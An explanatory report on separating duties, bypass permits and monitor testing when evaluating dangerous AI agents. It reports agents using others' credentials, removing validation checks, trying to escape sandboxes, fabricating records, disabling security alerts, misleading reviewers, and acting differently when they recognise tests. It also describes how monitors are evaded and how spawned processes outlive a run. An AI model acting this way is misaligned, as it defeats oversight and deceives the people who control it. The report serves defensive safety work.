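|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Operate, change, stop | Read | Read | Read | Read | Stop |
| Operator | Change, stop | Change, stop | Change | Read | Read | Change, stop |
| Owner of the monitor | Read | Read | Read | Change, stop | Read | Stop |
| Approver | Read | Nothing | Read | Read | Read | Stop |
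| Outside evaluator | Operate, change, stop | Read | Read | Read | Read | Stop |

Anyone can end the test, but restarting it should require at least two people. The operator maintains the emergency stop, while someone else maintains the monitors. If one person had both jobs, a single mistake or stolen password could disable both the monitors and the emergency stop.

Only the monitor's owner should be able to switch it off, and only with the approver's consent. The owner should not be able to run the test or edit the logs, and the approver should not be able to bypass the monitor. Switching the monitor off should end any run that depends on it.

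Nobody in the table can change the logs. Software adds the entries, and a separate administrator runs the storage. In a small organisation, the owner of the monitor may also have to run the storage. Immediately sending a copy of each entry to another department would then make deletions harder to hide.

An evaluator with only "read" in the safeguard settings column can still remove some safeguards if they can change the test copy. Trained refusals are part of the model, so retraining can remove them. An approver should therefore ask whether the evaluator plans to retrain the copy, and judge the outer containment as if the model will refuse nothing.

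The two evaluators have the same access, although outsiders may need read access more because they would otherwise have to take the developer's word for the settings. Read access to the live service covers its settings and versions, but not customers' data. The operator's control over both the live service and the test copy is a weak point. If the same people run both, they should use separate accounts so that they can't change the live service by mistake while preparing a test.

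An AI agent that helps with the test should have its own account, with no access to the live service, safeguard settings, monitors or emergency stop. If it uses the evaluator's account, it can read alerts about the agent under test and may pass them on.

A team of two cannot fill all these roles separately. One person could evaluate and operate, while the other approves bypasses and looks after the monitor. The second person could then approve their own request to disable the monitor, so someone outside the team should receive a notice whenever that happens. Combining the evaluator and approver roles would be worse, because the person who wants the result would decide how much risk to take for it.

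### A permit for four hours without a classifier

Suppose an evaluator wants to measure how well a new model can break into computer networks. The test needs 50 agents to work from 10:00 to 14:00 on a Tuesday with the cyber classifier off. A bypass permit for this run might look like the one below, though a real developer would choose its own numbers.

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Scope | One named classifier, on one test copy, for 50 agents and a fixed list of tasks; no internet access and no retraining |
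| Request | The evaluator, giving the reason and the planned hours |
| Approval | A security manager outside the evaluation team |
| Change | The operator turns the classifier off and on |
| Substitute monitoring | A network alarm, decoy credentials, an automatic stop and one person with no other duties |
| Expiry | 14:00 on the same day; at once if anyone postpones the test or changes the model |
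| Restoration | The operator ends the run and then turns the classifier on |
| Proof | A second person confirms that the classifier works and that nothing from the run is still active |

The permit's scope names the classifier because a vaguer phrase, such as "cyber safeguards off", could lead someone to turn off the network alarm too. It also limits the number of agents, so that a permit for 50 does not cover 500.

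The approver should understand what the classifier does and lose nothing if the test is delayed by a week. If senior leaders have already accepted the risk of this kind of test, the approver decides whether this run falls within what they accepted. The most useful question is what would stop the agents if the sandbox failed, and the approver should refuse if the answer is the classifier.

At 09:30 the operator tries to open an outside web page from the test machines and confirms that the attempt fails. The operator then triggers the network alarm to check that it works without the classifier and reaches the person on watch, and tests the emergency stop on a few idle agents. A colleague sends the classifier 20 prompts that it should block and records the results.

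At 10:00 the operator turns the classifier off, and the evaluator repeats a prompt that the classifier blocked at 9:30. If the prompt gets through, the classifier is probably off. An outside evaluator could run the same check without access to the developer's settings.

The person on watch cannot replace the classifier by reading every action. If each of the 50 agents takes an action every ten seconds, together they take 300 a minute. The agents would take 3,000 actions in the ten minutes someone might need to understand an alert and decide what to do, and 9,000 in the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows its staff to establish that a serious alert is false.

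Clear signs of an escape should therefore end the run automatically. These include a successful connection to an outside address and the use of a decoy, such as a fake password stored outside the test that no task requires. The agencies recommend such decoys, which they call canaries, to detect agents that exceed their intended limits. A blocked connection is a less clear sign, because it may only be a program checking for updates, so the person on watch decides what to do. If that person doesn't respond within five minutes, the run ends.

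The monitor should also send the stop mechanism a regular signal. If the signal stops at 11:40, the run ends, even if the agents have done nothing wrong. The evaluator loses the unfinished tasks and cannot keep the run going by offering to watch it personally. The monitor's owner repairs it, someone checks the repair, and the approver decides whether testing can resume under the permit, which still expires at 14:00.

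The permit should expire automatically, so that nobody has to remember to end it. The agents can run on credentials that stop working at 14:00, in line with the Australian advice. If the evaluator sees at 13:45 that the tasks will take longer, they can ask for an extension, but the permit still ends at 14:00 unless the approver agrees. If someone postpones the test, the permit lapses and the evaluator has to apply again.

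At 14:00 the operator ends the run before restoring the classifier. This can be difficult because, as Lu explains, programs the agent started, tasks it scheduled and work it delegated to other agents can continue after it stops. A program may also be set to start when it no longer receives a signal from the agent, so the operator has to disable that program before stopping the agent. The test environment must record everything each agent starts in a place the agents cannot edit.

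Lu proposes that an independent verifier, possibly a program, check for running processes, waiting tasks and permissions that still work. Discarding the test machines after one use makes this check simpler. If the agents did something unexpected, though, staff should first preserve the machines and records that investigators will need.

The colleague then resends the prompts that the classifier blocked that morning and confirms that it blocks and records them again. New prompts would be a poorer check, because even a working classifier misses some attacks. One that catches 95% of attacks would block all 20 in a new set only about 36% of the time, so a few misses would be weak evidence of a fault. The colleague also tries the prompts on the live service, in case the operator changed the wrong system. The permit closes when the colleague has recorded the results, and the evaluator's report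 notes any alerts and any departures from the terms.

All this takes perhaps an hour or two of staff time for a four-hour run, which is too much if a team repeats the same test every day. Lu suggests that teams reuse infrastructure and the evidence that it is safe, then focus on what has changed. An approver could grant a standing permit for identical runs, with automatic checks before each one. A new model, tool or network connection would require a fresh decision.

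### How can someone test the monitor itself?

A monitor test is harder to arrange because the evaluator wants to know how the monitor fails. Often the live monitor can stay on while the evaluator runs a replica on records of agents misbehaving, with no live agent involved.

A monitor's test result depends heavily on which attacks the evaluator uses. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers generated them. Someone other than the monitor's owner should choose the attacks, because the owner could pick easy ones without meaning to.

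A replica also cannot show whether the live monitor sees every agent, so an evaluator can only establish coverage by checking the developer's actual systems. METR found that Anthropic's monitors missed calls from subagents. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026), monika_j and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research propose that embedded evaluators test whether a developer's monitors cover all its internal uses of AI, whether they would detect an agent running without authorisation, and whether they can be trusted.

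For many live tests, the monitor can stay on. The evaluator does something harmless that should trigger the alarm, such as trying to open a decoy file, from different parts of the developer's systems. The monitor keeps watching everything else. Under the access table, this counts as briefly operating the monitor, so the evaluator needs consent from the monitor's owner, or from the approver if the owner must not know.

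Sometimes the evaluator also wants to know how staff respond, and people who know about a test may respond better than usual. At the software company GitLab, the *Red Team Rules of Engagement* covers "stealth operations", in which the company's own security testers imitate an attack. Each operation needs approval from a leader of the incident response team, the testers' senior manager and every "trusted participant", a category defined during planning. GitLab records the scope of the approval before the operation begins.

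In a test of an AI monitor, a trusted participant could hold a list of the planned attacks and their times. Staff would treat every alert as real. The participant would step in only if staff were about to do something disruptive, such as taking a live service offline, or if an alert matched no attack on the list. Without the list, the participant might mistake a real escape for part of the test.

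A few tests require disabling or weakening the monitor, for example to find out whether a run stops when the monitor fails. The safest choice is to run them on a replica with harmless tasks. If a test must use the live monitor, a second monitor should watch the same agents, and a named person should know about the test and be ready to restore the first one. The owner of the first monitor or another authorised person makes the change, under a permit with an expiry time.

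The second monitor must not depend on the first. If each misses 23% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, about 5% of attacks will get past both. If they use the same AI model and the same data, they may miss the same attacks, in which case the second adds almost nothing. The second monitor should have its own credentials and its own source of data, and preferably a different kind of model.

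The approver also has to check which other permits are active. A test that turns off the classifiers may be acceptable because the monitor is on, and vice versa. Running both kinds of test on the same agents at the same time would remove both protections, much like temporarily silencing the alarm that replaces a bypassed interlock. A single shared list of active permits, with a rule against such combinations, would prevent this.

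AI systems may be the best attackers for testing a monitor, but they are harder to control. NIST, NSA and CISA advise using them to attack controls only where actions outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems. They list such testing of critical systems as an area for future work. A developer could let an AI attacker work against an isolated replica, then have a person test the live monitor with harmless versions of the attacks that worked. This would miss faults that exist only in the live system and that the person doesn't think to test for.

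## Where do these rules stop fitting AI?

Some industrial rules also work well for AI agents, but others work only if the equipment is passive. A refinery can protect itself mainly by limiting what its staff do, because a relief valve on a test bench does not try to gain access to anything. An AI agent may use any password within its reach. Developers can also run thousands of copies of an agent at once, and some of those copies may be checking the work of others.

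### An agent with its tester's permissions

Suppose a developer's policy forbids evaluators from editing the monitor, but an evaluator's account can still edit it. A careful evaluator obeys the policy, but an AI agent running from the same account may never have seen it, or may find that editing the monitor is the quickest way to finish its task.

OpenAI has found similar behaviour in its own models. It gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for faults. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that these audits caught models using credentials that belonged to others, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, trying to leave a sandbox to recover lost data, and fabricating records without telling the user. In an earlier case inside the company, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat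 service. The agent applied the instruction to monitoring notifications too, and switched off security alerts.

A bypass permit would not have prevented the Slack incident, because the permit process starts with a request and nobody had asked for a bypass. The agent misunderstood an ordinary instruction and had enough permissions to act on its mistake.

Computer scientists have dealt with a simpler version of this problem for decades. In 1988 Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write to a protected directory containing a company's billing records. A user who didn't have permission to change those records asked the compiler to put its output in the billing file, and the compiler overwrote them. Hardy called such a program a "confused deputy".

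The best reply to the objection is therefore to apply least privilege to the agent as well, by giving it its own account, so that the evaluator's permissions no longer determine what the agent can do.

Giving an agent a separate account only helps if it cannot break into other accounts, and OpenAI's agents did obtain credentials for the company's monitoring sensors. A padlock that stops a technician will probably still stop them a year later, but a new model may get past a permission limit that held its predecessor. Developers therefore have to attack their own limits again whenever they test a more capable model.

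### One set of weights in two places

A spare valve on a test bench is physically separate from the valve on the tank, but the test copy and the live version of an AI model can be the same file of weights, loaded twice. Only settings then distinguish them, such as which classifiers run, which networks the machine can reach and which accounts can change those settings. One wrong setting can give the public or a contractor the unprotected version.

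From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic mistakenly ran a system for collecting contractor feedback without the classifier meant to block biological risks, according to *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026), a secondary account of the company's August 2026 risk report. The system handled about 133 million conversations with about 50,000 people. A switch intended for internal testing had turned off both the classifier's blocking and its logging. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the stored conversations. Staff then checked 62 high-risk ones that did not come from authorised attack testing, and found no misuse in which the model had given an attacker actionable help.

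This was a bypass with no expiry date, and a permit system could also have missed it if nobody knew that the switch affected the contractors' system. Two ordinary engineering measures would have been more likely to catch it. The live service could return no answers unless the classifier signals that it is running. Staff could also send every live system a daily prompt that the classifier should block, much as a plant tests a restored interlock with a simulated high level. The daily prompt would probably have exposed the fault within a day instead of nearly a year.

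Shared weights also have a large advantage. Engineers often have to test the only plant they have, but AI evaluators can copy a model's weights exactly, experiment on the copy and throw it away. They therefore have less need to touch the live system than a reactor's test engineers do. But the live model may have different tools, instructions and users from the copy, so an evaluator still has to check that these match.

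A developer has to guard the test copy of a model at least as carefully as the live one, because anything an attacker gains from the copy also works against the live model. A prompt that defeats the copy's trained refusals will probably defeat the public model's too, and someone who steals the copy has the same model the developer sells.

### When AI agents do the research

Evaluators, operators and approvers have so far been people, but AI agents now do a growing share of research and engineering at AI developers, including some safety work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, tested how well agents could do one kind of safety research.

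They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, in small open models. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier results, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes and a separate program scored the result.

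The score measured how far a method closed the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. If the untrained model scored 60% on a benchmark and the trained model scored 80%, the method closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which multiplies the results instead of adding them. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks but made no progress on a third would score zero, so agents could not score well by improving on one narrow test.

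For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The study compared the agents with people on seven of the behaviours, using ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The study also covered only problems that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. Agents seem weaker at creating such measures. Models designed new AI evaluations for Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according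 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The automated researchers worked under a strict segregation of duties. The operating system hid the final benchmark from them. The monitor approved one exact version of the code, so an agent that edited its code needed approval again. The scoring program rejected unapproved methods. Each agent had to finalize its written description before seeing any result. Software enforced these rules, so nobody had to rely on the agents to follow instructions.

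However, the monitor that approved the code was also Claude Opus 4.8. A later scan, in which Opus 4.8 again confirmed each case, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. In ten, the training data copied a benchmark's format, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer. Some attempts fell into more than one group. None of the attempts to mislead the reviewer reached the top three for its behaviour. The count leaves out any cheating that Opus 4.8 failed to recognise. Chen and colleagues also warn that an agent more intent on its score might tamper with the scoring or hide its conduct better.

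### How much of the work do agents lead?

Anthropic published figures in September 2026 on how much of its research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, meaning that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

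Anthropic reported these figures about itself and built the measure from its own Slack messages and other internal records. In an earlier outside review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

METR has since partly checked the broader trend. In an 11-week investigation published in November, it estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI but found that human researchers were still in control. This supports Anthropic's claim that AI does a lot of the work, but it does not test the 26% figure. Anthropic redacted much of the report. In a post reproduced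 in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

AI also does most of the checking. Anthropic's offline monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. If people spent half an hour on each flagged transcript, the company would need about 1,250 full-time reviewers. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. A rule that a second person must check everything would therefore be very expensive.

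### What is a second approver worth?

A second approver is useful when they can catch what the first missed. Suppose two approvers each miss 10% of problems. If their mistakes are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of problems get past both.

If their mistakes are correlated, the calculation needs a second term. For two reviewers with the same miss rate *p* and a correlation *r* between their misses, the chance that both miss a problem is

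*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

With *p* at 0.1 and *r* at 0.5, the chance that both reviewers miss a problem is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%, so the second reviewer now catches fewer than half of the first one's misses.

| Correlation between misses | Both reviewers miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
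| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | None |

Adding more copies of a model may not help. Suppose every copy misses the same 5.3% of problems and independently misses one in 20 of the rest. One copy then misses 10% of all problems and two copies miss 5.5%, as in the table's middle row. Ten copies still miss 5.3%, so a committee of ten would be far less reliable than it looked.

Two copies are unlikely to have a correlation of exactly 1, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next and the copies may have different instructions or information. A second copy also gives some protection against an attack on the first. If an agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and starts to obey them, a copy that never saw the page may refuse to approve its actions. Two copies are therefore better at catching random slips and hijacked agents than at catching misjudgements from their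 shared training.

An agent may also find it easier to fool a reviewer that is a copy of the same model, because it may be unusually good at predicting which excuse will work. One of the automated researchers that tried to mislead its reviewer wrote that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern".

A reviewer from a different model family should help, but probably less than the difference in family suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even across companies. When one model judged others, it tended to overrate those less accurate than itself, especially models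 from its own family.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger agreement on legal questions, where models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the others often outvoted it.

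These agreement rates measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while the correlation in the formula depends on how often they go wrong on the same problem. The studies also used exam questions, which are very different from requests to disable a safeguard. They are good evidence against assuming independence, but a developer can't use them to determine which row of the table applies.

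The voting result suggests that it would be better to let any one of several AI reviewers pause a test. A correct objection would then take effect even if the other 14 reviewers saw no problem. This would also cause more false alarms. If each of 15 reviewers independently objected to 2% of safe actions, together they would interrupt about 26% of them. A developer could accept that rate for a few important decisions, such as granting internet access, but not for every command.

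Giving reviewers different evidence may matter more than using different models. Lu recommends varying the models, the sources of evidence or the methods of assessment, but warns that this takes more computing, staff effort and time. One reviewer might read an agent's code while another sees only the network traffic it produced. A simple program that checks for outside connections shares no training with either.

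People are more independent, provided they look at the original evidence. If they read a summary written by the model that did the work, they can repeat its mistake. People also make the same mistakes as each other, as the seven people in the Millstone control room did, and sometimes the same mistakes as AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated safety research may contain systematic errors that both humans and agents fail to spot, which would leave everyone falsely confident. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are most worried about tasks without a clear test of success, and deciding whether a dangerous test is safe enough to run is often such a task.

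NASA requires reviewers to have their own budget. This rule has no direct equivalent for an AI reviewer, which earns no salary. The nearest equivalent would be a rule about who trains the AI, who writes its instructions and who can change either. If the evaluation team can rewrite the AI reviewer's instructions, the team is in effect approving its own requests.

### Models that recognise a test

Industrial testing relies on equipment performing the same way in service as it does in the test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect a laboratory emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. AI models may behave differently in a test even if nobody programmed them to.

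Models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple detector on the internal activity of six models and found that this activity differed between tests and real use in all six.

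A model that recognises a test may not act on that knowledge. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they measured an ability that a model might never use on its own. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested still behaved much the same. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

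When behaviour does change, it can get better or worse. A November 2026 study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI relied on for its account of the problem, compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar real programming work. Infobae reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed what the test measured, but in 22.8% when they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions, presumably because they took the genuine warning for a trick. The sample of six models is small, and the study matched tests to real cases only approximately.

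A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 had the opposite result. For a post on the forum LessWrong, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The model cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The comparison used a single task, and peralice describes the work as very tentative.

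Anthropic's own audits suggest that recognising a test now influences many of its models' choices. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's analysis of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. Without knowing the direction of the change, a reader cannot tell whether to trust the model more or less than its test results suggest.

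Some evidence therefore has to come from live use. Evaluators mainly need to read records of that use, and separation rules can allow this while still keeping them away from the live systems. Privacy is a harder problem, since METR's evaluators at Anthropic cannot see customer data. An operator could run an evaluator's search on the live records and return only totals or anonymised extracts, though the evaluator would then depend on the operator to run it honestly.

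Live records cannot replace tests run with safeguards off, because they show what a model does while its classifiers are running, and a dangerous ability may not appear in them until someone has used it to cause harm. They are more useful for checking whether the model behaves the same way in ordinary use as it does in tests. Anthropic has concluded that overseeing agents effectively will require new ways to monitor them after release.

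### What separation costs

Few people understand both an advanced model and the systems that monitor it. If a developer makes one of them the approver, it loses that person's help building the monitor or designing the test. If it appoints someone less qualified, the approver may sign whatever the evaluator requests, which adds delay but little safety.

Small developers also have too few staff to follow these rules. Five roles, each with a deputy to cover holidays and illness, require ten people. Keeping one person on watch around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs. A company with 15 employees cannot fill all these positions and still do development work.

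A small developer could fill staffing gaps with an AI evaluator, monitor and approver for less than the cost of one employee. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an automated researcher at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid people. But if all three agents are copies of one model, their roles are separate mostly in name.

A better approach is to match the degree of separation to the danger of the test. A small company testing a customer-service model with no network access can manage with peer review and a good log. But if it tests a capable hacking agent with the safeguards off, outsiders face as much danger as they would from the same test at a large company. The small company could rent a test environment and monitoring from a specialist, or leave the test to someone better equipped. Sharing infrastructure between organisations, as Lu suggests, would spread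 the cost, but a fault at one provider, such as Irregular, could then affect several developers.

Separation also adds handovers, which can lose information. If each handover passes on 90% of what matters, only about 66% is left after four. OpenAI lost knowledge of the agents' message board this way. In the DORA surveys, outside approval was associated with slower delivery.

Much of this loss is avoidable, because people in separate roles can share information even when their powers to change things are kept apart. The evaluator, operator and monitor's owner can read the same logs, as in the previous section's access table, and attend the same briefing. An approver's need for independence is no reason for a team to withhold information from them.

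### Which industrial rules still work?

| Industrial rule | Does it work for AI? | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Keep test and live systems apart | Yes | Check settings and credentials, since the model is the same on both sides |
| Let anyone stop a test | Yes | Let automatic controls and AI reviewers stop it too |
| Give every bypass an expiry time | Yes | End it early if a more capable model arrives |
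| Prove that a restored protection works | Yes | Repeat the check regularly on every live system |
| Divide risky work among several people | With changes | Give each agent its own account and count it as a separate party |
| Require a second approver | With changes | Choose one with different evidence or methods, and never just another copy |
| Require a qualified operator's consent to each action | Only for major decisions | Have people set the limits and let software apply them |
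| Rely on a written prohibition | No | Remove the technical power to break it |
| Assume that equipment behaves in service as it did in the test | No | Compare test results with records of live use |

Written prohibitions are still worth having, because clear instructions make agents overstep less often. But they are not enough on their own, because an agent has no job to lose, whereas a technician knows the plant can discipline anyone who ignores a sign.

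The consent rule stops fitting when decisions come too fast for a person to approve each one. A reactor operator can consent to each valve that a colleague moves, but Anthropic's online monitor analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026, or about 370 every second, according to Mint. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 that month, and a small team could look at all of those.
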